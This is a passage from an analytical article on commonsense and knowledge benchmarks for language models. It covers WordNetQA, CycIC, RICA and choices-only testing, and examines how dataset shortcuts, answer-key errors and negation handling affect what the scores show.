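Fine-tuning could turn a model into a specialist in WordNet questions that can no longer answer science questions, and its score would then be little evidence about the original model. The researchers therefore trained each model with many settings and kept the version with the best average of its probe and science exam scores. They call the loss on the science exams the inoculation cost. For RoBERTa it was between 0.7 and 2.2 points, depending on the probe. For ESIM, a weaker network that predates models like BERT, it was between 5 and 7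 points, and ESIM still scored no more than about 61% on any of the probes.

Inoculation does not control for artefacts and may even increase their effect. The examples that teach a model the format can also teach it that the most general term is usually right. The choices-only RoBERTa learned to score 57.3% from 3,000 such examples, so the full model's rise from 71.0% to 87.7% on "is a type of" questions may come partly from this pattern. Its rise from 77.1% to 89.3% on definitions is more likely to reflect knowledge, because the answer is much harder to guess from the choices alone. The gain from 100 examples should also be checked by training a choices-only model on those examples and seeing whether it improves.

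### Getting every question about a concept right

Someone who knows what trousers are should be able to answer any question about them, whatever the distractors. Richardson and Sabharwal group all the questions of one type about a concept into a cluster and measure cluster-level accuracy, the share of clusters in which the model gets every question right. The table shows the results on the development set after inoculation, along with those of the best choices-only model.

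| Type of question | Average questions per cluster | RoBERTa, single questions | RoBERTa, whole clusters | Choices only, whole clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 10 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 14.7% |
| Synonym | 6 | 81.2% | 61.7% | 18.5% |
| "Is a type of" | 5 | 77.7% | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| More specific kind | 11 | 81.2% | 36.7% | 4.1% |

RoBERTa's scores drop by 14 to 44 points when a cluster counts as correct only if the model answers every question in it correctly. Some drop is inevitable under this rule. If a model answered each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it would get all n questions in a cluster right with probability pⁿ. For the definitions, that is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. The actual figure was 75%, so the errors were concentrated in a minority of concepts. The same calculation gives about 10% for the more specific kinds, where the actual figure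 was 36.7%. These comparisons are rough because clusters vary in size and many questions in a cluster differ only in their distractors.

The large drop for the more specific kinds therefore doesn't show that RoBERTa's knowledge was patchier there than elsewhere. Those clusters are the largest, and larger clusters are more likely to contain a faulty question. If 5% of the questions had a wrong answer key, about 43% of clusters with 11 questions would contain at least one. Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge both problems and call the measure crude.

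Requiring a model to answer every question in a cluster correctly filters out lucky guesses, but not a shortcut that works every time. On "is a type of" questions, the choices-only model got every question right for 34.6% of the concepts. If its errors were independent, its accuracy of about 62% on single questions would have produced only about 9%. A model that picks the most general term would show this pattern, because a term that is more general than one set of distractors will usually be more general than the next. So getting a whole cluster right doesn't prove that a model understands the concept, or can even identify which concept the questions are about.

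### Newer tests of the same knowledge

Scores for recent models on WordNetQA and DictionaryQA are hard to find, but other researchers have tested much the same knowledge with new questions. Models did much better on word meanings than on the "is a type of" relation.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task close to DictionaryQA's, in which they saw a word in a passage and chose among its WordNet meanings. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, and these differences are too small to rank the three. *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as systems built specially for the task.

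Even here, a shortcut that ignores the passage and always picks the word's most frequent meaning scores 61.6%. It might also work to some extent on DictionaryQA. The choices-only baselines could not have used it directly because they never saw the word.

Errors in the answer key also lowered scores on the new test. Philippov and colleagues had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspect items, then changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% against the original key, 91.8% against an earlier correction and 95.6% against the new one. GPT-5.5 had helped to select the suspect items, but Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, also gained 3.3 points from the last round of corrections. WordNetQA may have fewer such errors, because its example sentences come from WordNet itself, while the answers in the new test came from people who labelled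 ordinary text. However, no expert has reviewed WordNetQA's key in this way.

*Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (2024) tested models on the "is a type of" relation in several classification systems, including ones for shopping and biology. Llama-3-70B averaged 79.1% on the multiple-choice questions. In most of the systems, accuracy tended to fall from the broad categories at the top to the specific ones at the bottom. RoBERTa similarly had trouble with concepts several levels down.

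*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) describes a harder test, which gives a model two WordNet definitions without the words they define. The model must say how the two concepts are related, first in one order and then in the other. An answer counts only if it is right both ways, so a model can't succeed just by recognising that one definition sounds like a category. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. On the "is a type of" relation, the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.72, compared with 0.26 for random guessing.

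On average, the models got 22% of these pairs right in both orders and 39% in only one. In about two-thirds of the pairs they got half right, they gave the same answer both times, as if trousers could be a type of garment and garments a type of trousers. A distractor like "jeans" tests for this confusion.

These results probably understate what the best current models know. Cao and colleagues turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and had them answer with a single digit. Many of the 17 models were small, and the scores average over 25 language combinations, including pairs with one definition in Greek and the other in Japanese.

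## CycIC: questions generated from the Cyc rule base

The program behind WordNetQA could generate questions only about definitions and how concepts are related. Cyc's rules also cover what people do, how long things take and what happens to a vase when it hits concrete, so questions generated from them can include a short story and require several steps of reasoning. Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc, released a test made of such questions in 2020, the Cyc Intelligence Challenge (CycIC). It has true-or-false questions, where guessing scores 50%, and five-choice questions, where guessing scores 20%.

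Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, report 6,570 multiple-choice questions in the training set and 947 in the development set. The copy of CycIC on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, labels most questions with one or more categories. There are at least 15 categories, including "arithmetic", "temporal reasoning", "norms" and "theory of mind".

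The Allen Institute for AI hosted the leaderboard. The top score was 91.3% by late August 2020 and at least 94.0% a year later. Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) reported the 94.0% score in *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, for a large language model they had trained on six other commonsense benchmarks and then on CycIC.

### What Cyc contributes to a question

One question on Hugging Face describes a basketball team that admits only females who like purple mangosteens and a rugby team that admits only males who like mangos. Daisy's sister-in-law, Billie, likes all purple fruits. Which team could Billie join?

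The stem does not state that a sister-in-law is female or that a purple mangosteen is a purple fruit. Cyc contains both facts, and its inference program can combine them with the stem to derive the answer, basketball. The question therefore comes with a complete record of the intended reasoning, which OpenBookQA's crowd workers could not reliably provide.

However, a test-taker doesn't need that reasoning. The stem never mentions three of the five choices: soccer, hockey and baseball. Of the two teams left, only basketball has a rule containing the word "purple", which also appears in the description of Billie's tastes.

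Many of the stories repeat with different details. *Question templates in the CycIC training set* (Davis, 2020) describes ten templates that together produced 2,725 training questions.

| Template | Format | Training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Duke and Ginger bet on whether any X is a Y | Five choices | 673 |
| April returns a missed call some hours later | Five choices | 639 |
| Strange Town allows each activity in only one place | Five choices | 327 |
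| Basil shops in Dill Town, and Lily's location depends on his | Five choices | 285 |
| Misty drops or throws one of two objects off a roof | True or false | 247 |
| Jerome receives one of two objects | True or false | 153 |
| Who did something affecting a certain person? | Five choices | 136 |
| What typically lasts a certain time? | Five choices | 136 |
| Cliff has friends in one town and enemies in another | True or false | 116 |
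| A car has just passed its inspection | Five choices | 13 |

Little of the reasoning in the Dill Town questions may depend on Cyc. In one, Pepper's Store is the only place to buy fruit and Cherry's Store the only place to buy flowers. Whenever Basil is at Pepper's, Lily is at Carrot's, and whenever he is at Cherry's, she is at Rose's. The question asks where Lily is when Basil is buying purple mangosteens. The only fact missing from the stem is that purple mangosteens are fruit. The stem gives the other steps in the same order every time.

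### Four templates and their shortcuts

In one CycIC question, Duke, a controller, bets Ginger, a secretary, that no sea is a picnic ham. The test-taker must say who won, choosing from "librarian", "secretary", "accountant", "mathematician" and "travel agent". They are supposed to work out that seas and hams are disjoint categories, meaning that nothing belongs to both, so Duke won. The answer is "accountant", because a controller is a kind of accountant.

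Davis found that the two categories are disjoint in all or almost all of these questions. The person who made the bet therefore nearly always wins, and a model that has learned this can ignore the categories. It only has to find that person's profession and match it to an answer choice, which often uses the same word.

"Almost all" may slightly overstate how often the bettor wins. In ten of the bet questions on Hugging Face, the bettor wins eight times. The two losing bets are that no animal is a rough-skinned newt and that no pencil is a mechanical device, the latter presumably because Cyc includes mechanical pencils. Ten questions are too few to estimate the true rate, but always choosing the bettor would score 80% on them, compared with 50% for guessing between the two professions. The dataset labels these questions "theory of mind", although answering them doesn't require considering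 what Duke or Ginger is thinking.

In Davis's first example, Rob gobbles Melody, Melody commends Charity, and the question is who did something affecting Melody. The choices are Joy, Charity, Daisy, Cliff and Rob. Joy, Daisy and Cliff do not appear in the story, so Davis calls them useless as distractors. Ruling them out raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 50%.

A second rule narrows the choices further, because the answer is never the person who was affected. Another example asks who affected Rob, after Charity has intimidated him and he has derided her. Only Rob and Charity are both in the story and among the choices, so the answer must be Charity. Across Davis's three examples and four similar questions on Hugging Face, the two rules leave one candidate in three questions and two candidates in each of the other four. A model that guessed between those two would average 71%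 without knowing what any of the verbs meant or which of them were passive.

In one CycIC question template, April misses a call at a given hour, such as 10 a.m., and returns it a given number of hours later, such as 11. The question asks when she returned it. There are 24 possible hours and 12 possible delays, so the template has only 288 different stems. The training set contains 639 of these questions, so more than half repeat an earlier stem. One stem, with a call at noon and a delay of one hour, occurs eight times.

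Repetition lets a model memorise answers, even though the distractors may change. If the program picks the hour and delay at random, a new missed-call question has about an 89% chance of using a stem from the training set:

1 − (287/288)⁶³⁹ ≈ 0.89

So a high score on this template does not show whether a model can add hours on a clock. Questions about a call at 10:20 or a delay of 15 hours would test this better, because no memorised stem would contain the answer.

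The repeated stems also make the dataset less varied than its size suggests. The stems about missed calls and bets together account for about a fifth of the multiple-choice training questions.

In one CycIC question, Misty has a glass jar and a monitor and drops the monitor off the roof. The task is to judge whether the thing she dropped is likely to be damaged when it hits the concrete. The jar is there as a distraction, but Davis points out that models of the time, such as BERT, could easily have ignored it. In one version, both objects are porcelain figurines, so even a model that confused them would get the right answer.

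This shortcut lets a model skip working out which object fell, so the question tests only the simple fact that a fall breaks a monitor but not a blanket. It saves less work than the other shortcuts because the model still needs that fact to answer.

### Clues in the choices

A choices-only baseline would reveal none of the four shortcuts, because they all depend on the question stem. Kejriwal and Shen suggested testing models with the questions hidden, but left this for future work.

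A few of the published questions suggest that such a test might find a shortcut. In four of the seven questions about who affected whom, the choices are the same five names: Charity, Cliff, Daisy, Joy and Rob. In the other three, Melody replaces Charity, and each time Melody is the right answer. The program may have taken distractors from a fixed list of five names and included Melody only when she was the answer. If so, a model could pick her without reading the story. Three questions are too few to establish this, but a count over the whole training set would show whether the pattern holds.

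Other questions have distractors of the wrong type. One asks what immediately follows 2 p.m., with the choices "December", "January", "November", "Wednesday" and "3 p.m." Only "3 p.m." is a time of day, so a test-taker could choose it without knowing which hour follows 2 p.m. QASC has the same weakness because researchers borrowed answers from unrelated questions, whereas the CycIC program seems to have drawn hours, days and months from a single pool of sequential items.

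### Wrong and odd questions

Davis says the car inspection questions are wrong. One asks which part of a Dodge that has just passed inspection has no issues, and the choices are a CD player, a tinted car window, a DVD player, a radar system and a bumper. The template is written as if an inspection covers only one of these. But a car with a broken window or a missing front bumper would fail, so at least two choices are defensible.

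The questions about how long things last have ungrammatical answer choices, such as "fallings asleep", "watchings a movie at the cinema" and "July fifths". One question is about what typically lasts 60 seconds. Its choices include "changes of device state", and Davis was surprised that these would have a typical length. The intended answer is probably the first stage of a Minuteman III missile's flight, since its motor burns for about a minute, which is specialist knowledge of weapons engineering rather than common sense.

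The copy on Hugging Face includes the answer key, and some of its answers are stranger than the questions:

- A person born in July 1947 is a "child" in June 1952, although "preschool-age child" is also a choice and describes a four-year-old better.
- Every fish market in Yellow Town is "pastel gray", and Olive needs a lobster. The right colour of store is "grayish yellow".
- Strange Town allows team sports only in the theater district, and Daisy is playing badminton. She is in "the physical universe".

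The badminton answer is logical if Cyc does not class badminton as a team sport, because the rules of Strange Town then don't say where Daisy is, and the physical universe is the only safe answer. But most people would probably choose the theater district, another of the choices. A person also can't work out the colour of the fish market without knowing how Cyc, or whatever colour chart it relies on, classifies pastel gray. On questions like these, a model gets credit for agreeing with Cyc even where ordinary common sense suggests a different answer.

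Some stems are garbled. One bet is that "no whale is two dining room residence", and in another, on Hugging Face, Ginger "is a direction", presumably instead of a director. A model using the shortcut in the bet questions never has to interpret the categories, so garbled text may penalise a careful reader more than it penalises the model.

### What a high score shows

A model could score above 90% because it has the knowledge in Cyc, can reason, or has learned the question templates. The leaderboard scores cannot show which, since the top models were trained on thousands of CycIC questions. The development set also reuses the templates, for example in a question about what typically lasts about a day, so accuracy on that set mainly measures how well a model handles familiar stories with new details.

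To test how much this training matters, Kejriwal and Shen fine-tuned a RoBERTa-based system on each of five benchmarks separately, then evaluated it on CycIC's multiple-choice development questions.

| Training benchmark | Accuracy on CycIC |
|---|---|
| CycIC | 81.1% |
| Social IQa | 50.8% |
| aNLI (explaining how a story got from start to end) | 44.2% |
| PIQA | 37.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing what happens next) | 35.1% |

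Models trained on other benchmarks lost the most performance when tested on CycIC. The model trained on CycIC also did worse on each of the other four benchmarks than any other model. Kejriwal and Shen conclude that the models probably learned biases of individual datasets. This is plausible, but CycIC also had by far the smallest training set, which could explain some of the poor transfer from it.

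The other models' low scores in the table may reflect the unfamiliar question format rather than a lack of knowledge. All four gave the same wrong answer when asked which of an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk and a bookcase is usually bigger than the others. It is hard to believe that RoBERTa had learned nothing about the size of aircraft, so the format more likely caused the error. The gain of at least 30 points from training on CycIC therefore combines the effects of learning the format, Cyc's categories and shortcuts. Training on only a hundred or so examples, as Richardson and Sabharwal did with their WordNet questions, could help to separate the effect of learning the format from the other two.

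Results from 2023 have a similar problem. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned each pairing of a question and an answer choice into a statement and asked models whether it was true. GPT-4 scored 53% on CycIC, GPT-3.5 51.6% and FLAN-T5 69.9%, all without any known training on it. The Vera model, which had been trained on it, scored 91.7%. But the models were given one statement at a time, and a claim that an oven is "bigger than the others" can't be judged without knowing what the others are. GPT-4 also had to answer yes or no, with ties broken at random, which Liu and colleagues say may understate its ability. FLAN-T5's score is more informative because the model answered more than two-thirds of the questions correctly even in this awkward format and without known training on CycIC. Evidently, much of the benchmark could be answered from general knowledge and reading ability.

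The skill tested also varies by template. A high score on the Dill Town questions would be fair evidence that a model can tell fruit from flowers, but weaker evidence that it can reason, because a model that has seen the same chain of steps 285 times can learn it as a fixed routine. A high score on the bets would be little evidence of either ability. The most direct test would be to keep whole templates out of the training set and see whether the model could solve them.

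Davis was more interested in what the questions reveal about Cyc. In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Davis had argued that an evaluation should measure Cyc's coverage, since nearly all of its facts are presumably true. Davis also complained that Cyc's makers had published very few examples of what it could do, mostly simple inferences about categories, and suggested that they design a public task of their own. After reading CycIC's questions, Davis concluded that Cyc sorts an enormous number of things into categories, but that its methods of inference are a haphazard assortment. The questions support the claim about categories better than the claim about inference. Whoever wrote the templates may have chosen simple inferences because they are easy to put into English, and Cyc may be able to do much more.

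### The case for generated questions

Most of these faults are easy to fix because a program generates the questions. Someone who finds a bias in a crowdsourced dataset has to pay people to write new questions, but Cycorp could correct all 673 bets by changing the program so that half of them involve overlapping categories. It could also use only people from the story as distractors and delete repeated stems. However, the program also copies any mistake in a template into every question made from it.

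The other advantage is control over the inference. In the template about Cliff's friends, Cliff likes everyone from one town, opposes everyone from another and has never heard of anyone else, so changing only Joy's town can change the answer. The program also generates 17 ways of asking about the relationship, such as whether Cliff "opposes" Joy or the two "are pals". Researchers could use these variations to check whether a model's answers are consistent, which is much harder with unrelated questions written by different people. RICA, another benchmark built from rules, goes further by replacing familiar words with invented ones.

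Cycorp later released CycIC3, also called CycIC-entangled, which has only true-or-false questions. One statement to judge is that a wine glass thrown against a wooden floor will probably shatter. This format has no irrelevant names to rule out, but it raises the expected score from guessing to 50%. The public development set has 200 questions, and Cycorp puts human accuracy on them at 100%.

The original questions have since become training data. Vera's training data included 6,521 of them, alongside questions from 18 other datasets. *tasksource* (2023), a large collection of datasets converted to common formats for training models on many tasks at once, also includes CycIC. Its copy of the five-choice questions is free to download from Hugging Face as *cycic_multiplechoice*, under an open licence. A model trained on either collection has already been trained on CycIC questions, so its CycIC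 score is not zero-shot.

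## RICA: commonsense rules restated with invented words

A language model can learn that a monitor breaks when it falls off a roof from reading about broken monitors, without learning a general rule about falling objects. RICA, a benchmark that researchers at the University of Southern California built in 2020 and 2021, replaces the names of things with invented words so that a model has no such facts to recall. In one item, a prindag is lighter than a fluberg, and the model must choose whether the prindag should float "more" or "less", so guessing scores 50%. *Can BERT Reason?* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) described the first version, and *RICA* (Zhou, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) added thousands of rules from ConceptNet and ATOMIC.

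### From a rule to a sentence

Take the rule that a lawyer knows more about the law than the client. It becomes a test item in five stages:

1. The researchers define a few basic logical statements. REL(A, B, r) means that A is B's r, PROP(A, p, x) means that A has property p to degree x, and MORE(x, y) means that x is greater than y.
2. They combine these into a logical template: REL(A, B, r) → PROP(A, p, x) ∧ PROP(B, p, y) ∧ MORE(x, y). In words, if A is B's r, then A has more of property p than B does.
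3. A program fills the slots. For rules about roles, it takes a list of occupations from Wikipedia and looks up in ConceptNet what people in each occupation can do. Here r is "lawyer" and p is "knowledge of the law".
4. The program restates the rule using negation, opposites, paraphrases and a different order. One result is "A is B's lawyer, so A is less ignorant of the law than B".
5. It replaces A and B with random strings of 3 to 12 letters and leaves out the comparing word: "Prindag is Fluberg's lawyer, so Prindag is ___ ignorant of the law than Fluberg."

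Models like BERT learned language by filling in blanks, so they get this item right if they rank "less" above "more". GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, writes from left to right, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two complete sentences.

Other rules come from ATOMIC, such as that someone who forces something on another person is probably the pushier of the two. INK Lab, the group behind the benchmark, reports on its *RICA* page that the program collected 43,000 rules and wrote 257,000 statements from them. People checked 10,000 of the statements. The researchers also wrote 1,600 statements by hand. Of these, 1,440 come from 60 rules about materials, physical properties and social life, each written in 24 versions. The rest are about the order of events, such as whether someone was hungry before or after eating dinner.

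### Twenty-four versions of one rule

One of the hand-written rules is that wide things have trouble getting through cracks. The rule has eight possible endings, shown in the table, and each can appear in three orders. The first is the original, "A is wider than B, so A ...". The second swaps the names in the premise ("B is wider than A, so A ..."), and the third swaps them in the conclusion ("A is wider than B, so B ..."). Either swap reverses the answer. There is no fourth order because swapping both would only exchange two meaningless names.

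| Ending | Answer in the original order | Answer after either swap |
|---|---|---|
| finds it ___ to slip through cracks | harder | easier |
| does not find it ___ to slip through cracks | easier | harder |
| finds it ___ to be blocked by cracks | easier | harder |
| does not find it ___ to be blocked by cracks | harder | easier |
| is ___ at fitting into openings | worse | better |
| is not ___ at fitting into openings | better | worse |
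| is ___ impeded by small openings | more | less |
| is not ___ impeded by small openings | less | more |

A model that relies on word association might connect "wider" and "cracks" with "harder". If it answers "harder" every time, it gets three of the six statements about slipping through cracks right. A model that follows the order but ignores "not" also scores 50%, because it gets the 12 plain statements right and the 12 negated ones wrong.

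A model that handled the order and the negations correctly but had the rule backwards would get all 24 wrong. If it had some rules right and others backwards, it should score near 100% on the former and near zero on the latter. In the 2020 study, RoBERTa-large scored close to 50% on every rule, which suggests that it wasn't applying any version of the rules, right or wrong.

Zhou and colleagues reported average accuracy, but the design would also suit an all-or-nothing score like the cluster-level accuracy used for WordNetQA. Random guessing would get all 24 versions of a rule right about once in 17 million attempts.

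The versions are not quite logically equivalent, although the researchers describe them that way. "Not easier" is also true if A and B find it equally hard, so the negated versions are slightly weaker than the plain ones. This doesn't change which of the two words is right, but it makes some of the English awkward.

### At chance, before and after training

People scored 91.7% on RICA. The table shows the accuracy of models of the time before and after fine-tuning on the generated statements that people had checked. The fine-tuning data included each statement with ten different pairs of invented words.

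| Model | Generated, zero-shot | Generated, fine-tuned | Hand-written, zero-shot | Hand-written, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 49.2% | 85.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 51.8% | 84.7% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| BART | 47.5% | 79.7% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| ERNIE | 48.0% | 87.4% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 | 51.3% | 71.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on new generated statements by 20 to 39 points but brought little or no improvement on the hand-written ones. On 1,600 statements, random guessing would score between about 48% and 52% in 95% of attempts. RoBERTa-large trained on 100,000 generated statements had the highest hand-written score in the study, 53.9%, about four points above the 50% expected from guessing.

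The models may have learned something specific to the generated statements. ERNIE, a language model with added information about named entities, reached 87.4% after training on 5% of them, and the full training set added nothing. Richardson and Sabharwal took a similarly fast gain on their WordNet questions as a sign that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to learn the format. If that were the whole explanation here, scores on the hand-written statements should have risen too, since they use the same format. A shortcut in the generated statements would explain the results better, though Zhou and colleagues did not identify one. The hand-written statements may also be harder because they use the full range of negations and swaps, while the generated ones average only six versions per rule.

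### The bias towards positive words

The models in the 2020 study picked "more" over "less" 94% of the time, "better" over "worse" 93% of the time and "easier" over "harder" 81% of the time, although each word in a pair was right equally often. Zhou and colleagues then measured accuracy separately for statements where the right answer was a positive word ("more", "better" or "easier") and those where it was a negative one. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies.

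| | Positive word is right | Negative word is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 89.9% | 12.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-2 | 77.7% | 20.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 50.9% | 48.3% | 49.6% |
| COMET, trained on ConceptNet | 69.8% | 29.4% | 49.6% |
| People | 83.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% |

A model that picks the positive word 90% of the time, whatever the statement says, will be right on 90% of the statements where that word is correct and 10% of the rest. These two accuracies always add up to 100% for such a model, so a higher sum indicates that a model is responding to the content. The sum is about 102% for RoBERTa-large and about 169% for people.

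Rules drawn from ConceptNet and ATOMIC tend to have "more" as the answer, because these knowledge bases mostly record what things are or can do. On a test made only of such statements, RoBERTa-large could have scored about 90% by favoring positive words, and the score would have looked like evidence of common sense. RICA's restated versions make the negative word correct half the time, so favoring positive words no longer helps.

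Fine-tuning largely removed GPT-2's bias, but the model then guessed almost evenly between the two words and was no more accurate. COMET, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on the ConceptNet knowledge base, did no better.

The researchers describe this as a bias towards positive meaning, but word frequency could explain at least part of it. "More" is a very common word, and it isn't positive in a statement such as "A is more insensitive than B".

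Another experiment added the missing knowledge to the input. For example, the input included the facts that A is made of glass, that B is made of stone and that glass is more transparent than stone, and the models had to choose whether A is "more" or "less" transparent. RoBERTa, GPT-2 and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, were nearly perfect. But when the conclusion was that A is "not ___ transparent", they did worse than they had without the extra fact. They seem to have copied "more" from that fact in both cases. This fits the other results, since a model that cannot handle "not" will fail half of RICA even if it has the relevant knowledge.

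### What invented words control for

The invented words did not cause the low scores. In the 2020 study, Zhou and colleagues replaced them with ordinary personal names in the 480 statements about social life, and the results hardly changed. The model also gave the same answer for all ten pairs of invented words in 93% of statements.

However, the invented words hide only part of each statement. In "A is made of glass and B is made of stone, so A is more transparent", only A and B are replaced, and a model may have read many times that glass is transparent. It may also have read many times that lawyers know the law. A model can therefore answer correctly by recalling a rule and applying it, and RICA's scores don't show whether it did this or worked out a rule it had never read. That is reasonable for a test of common sense, which consists largely of remembered rules, but a high score wouldn't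 show that a model can reason about unfamiliar situations.

Invented names can remove more information when they replace the names of things with real properties. *WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 open models could infer from sentences such as "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" that wugs are leafy vegetables. Scores rose significantly when real things replaced the wugs and daxes, because a model can then answer using learned facts about vegetables. The people's names in the RICA experiment carried no such information, so unsurprisingly they made no difference.

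Invented words may not hide what a longer text describes. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced the content words of English texts with nonsense, so that one began "At the ghybe of the swuint". Language models could often recover something close to the original, in this case "At the start of the story". RICA's short sentences offer fewer clues to what a prindag might be, but in a longer test built the same way, a model might work out what the invented names stood for.

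Replacing the names of objects with invented words also removes the context that would show whether a rule applies. One hand-written rule is that if A is heavier than B, A is better at sinking. But sinking depends on density, so a heavy log floats and a light coin sinks. When the objects are a prindag and a fluberg, a test-taker can only follow the default. A model that takes density into account cannot answer that it depends on the objects, and may be marked wrong.

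The generated rules are more doubtful than the hand-written ones. One says that if A is more square than B, A is better at dividing two spaces. For each of the 10,000 statements, two annotators compared it with its opposite and chose the one that followed common sense. They disagreed on about 2,500 pairs, which went to three more annotators, and 300 statements ended up reversed. Agreement was 0.72 in the first round and 0.52 in the second, where 1 is complete agreement. The second figure is lower because that round contained only disputed pairs. But the annotators had to choose one of the two statements, so this check could correct a rule that was backwards but could not remove one that made little sense in either direction. The hand-written statements are better evidence, and people's score of 91.7% suggests that most of RICA's answers are clear enough.

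### How far the result still holds

INK Lab's leaderboard lists only BERT, RoBERTa, ERNIE, BART and GPT-2, all from 2018 and 2019, so the lab's conclusion that models perform no better than chance applies only to those models. Evidence from similar tests of newer models suggests that the best current ones would score well above chance on RICA, especially if they could reason before answering.

Invented words alone are no longer much of an obstacle. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and two other models read sentences introducing made-up verbs and had to say whether each verb was about giving something to someone or moving along with it. All three models answered all 40 items correctly.

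*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) is closer to RICA because it uses rules that hold by default. A model reads some rules about things with made-up names, then receives new facts one at a time and has to say whether a conclusion still follows, choosing from three possible answers. GPT-5.1 averaged 72.5%, compared with 46.2% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and models that reasoned at length did clearly better than the others. The prompt states the rules, so a model only has to apply them, not remember them.

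The models were also biased toward keeping an earlier answer. On the default rules, GPT-5.1 was right on only 3.5% of the updates that should have made it abandon a "yes". Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on facts that supported its earlier answer than on facts that undermined it. With extended reasoning turned on, the gap shrank to about one point.

Models from early 2025 still showed the preference for "more". *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) gave six models simple arithmetic problems about two people, such as how long each spent on home repairs, and asked for a one-word comparison. When the question was neutrally worded and "more" was the wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose it 26% of the time and the small Qwen2.5-3B 93% of the time. Putting "less" in the question pushed the errors towards "less", so the models were partly repeating the comparison word they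 had just read, much as RoBERTa had copied "more". Asking them to reason step by step reduced the effect.

Language models still handle negation poorly in 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave eight models prompts and negated versions of them. Depending on the model, the answer changed only 29% to 63% of the time, and even GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out. *WUGNECTIVES* found a related problem with "although". From "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader should conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables, but the open models consistently scored at chance on sentences like this. Training models to reason improved results on most connecting words but did not solve the problem with "although".

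Models answer less consistently when a claim is reworded as its opposite than when it is reworded in other ways. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) checked whether models' answers about a claim being true matched their answers about it being false. For every model tested, this mismatch was larger than the mismatch between ordinary paraphrases. But explicit negation increased the mismatch for the Qwen and Llama models and reduced it for Gemma, so the word "not" can't be the only cause.

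RICA would be easy to rerun, but the results would be harder to interpret. Its statements have been online for years, and a model trained on them may have memorized which word goes with which sentence, even if the invented names change. Newly written rules would avoid this problem, and the same 24 versions could then show whether a model that gets the plain statement right still does so when the names are swapped or a "not" is added.

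## Language models that answer without seeing the question

A choices-only test hides the whole question, whereas RICA hides only the names of things. Models from 2018 to 2021 had to be trained on the choices to do well on such a test. Large language models need only a prompt, and on some benchmarks they pick the right answer about twice as often as they would by guessing. Researchers accept these scores but disagree about whether they discredit the benchmarks.

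### The first experiments, in 2024

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models choices-only prompts, which include the answer choices but not the question. They tested LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC's school science questions. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 worked examples. The models clearly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 had the largest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline.

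The researchers first checked whether the models had memorised the answers. One prompt showed the question with the right answer in all four positions, so only a model that remembered the letter could do better than guessing. Two others left the choices blank or omitted them. The models beat the majority baseline on these prompts only once, by a small margin. Memorised letters are therefore an unlikely explanation, but these prompts would not detect a model that remembered an answer's wording without its letter.

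Next, the models judged each choice separately as true or false. If a model accepted *k* choices and the right one was among them, it got 1/*k* of a point. It got nothing if it accepted only wrong choices, and a quarter of a point if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw the four choices together, so comparing the choices helped them.

A model can use the whole set of choices to infer the missing question. The researchers had each model write the question and then answer it in a separate prompt. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as picking an answer directly. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the benchmark lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 pairings, so the invented questions carried useful information. The researchers then read 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the right choice.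 In 42% of them, its question tested the same knowledge as the original, though the wording was never identical. For example, a short question about high demand for lumber and a low supply of trees counted as a match for a long one about logging companies that don't replant.

In a further sample of 100 ARC items, the question LLaMA-2 guessed matched the original in 28, was different but answerable in 57, and had no answer among the choices in 15. Correct answers to the 57 different questions would match the real answer key 29.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that even a wrongly guessed question tends to lead to the right answer, but with only 57 items, a score of 29.3% could easily be due to chance.

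They also trained an older model, T5-Large, on the choices alone. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a program generated the distractors, so differences in style may reveal the answers. On ARC, it scored close to the majority baseline. The researchers conclude that the large models' success on ARC comes from their general training, not from quirks of the dataset. That is plausible, but T5 may have missed some quirks, since COMET(BART) scored nine points above chance on ARC's choices alone in the study by Branco and colleagues.

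### Twelve newer models

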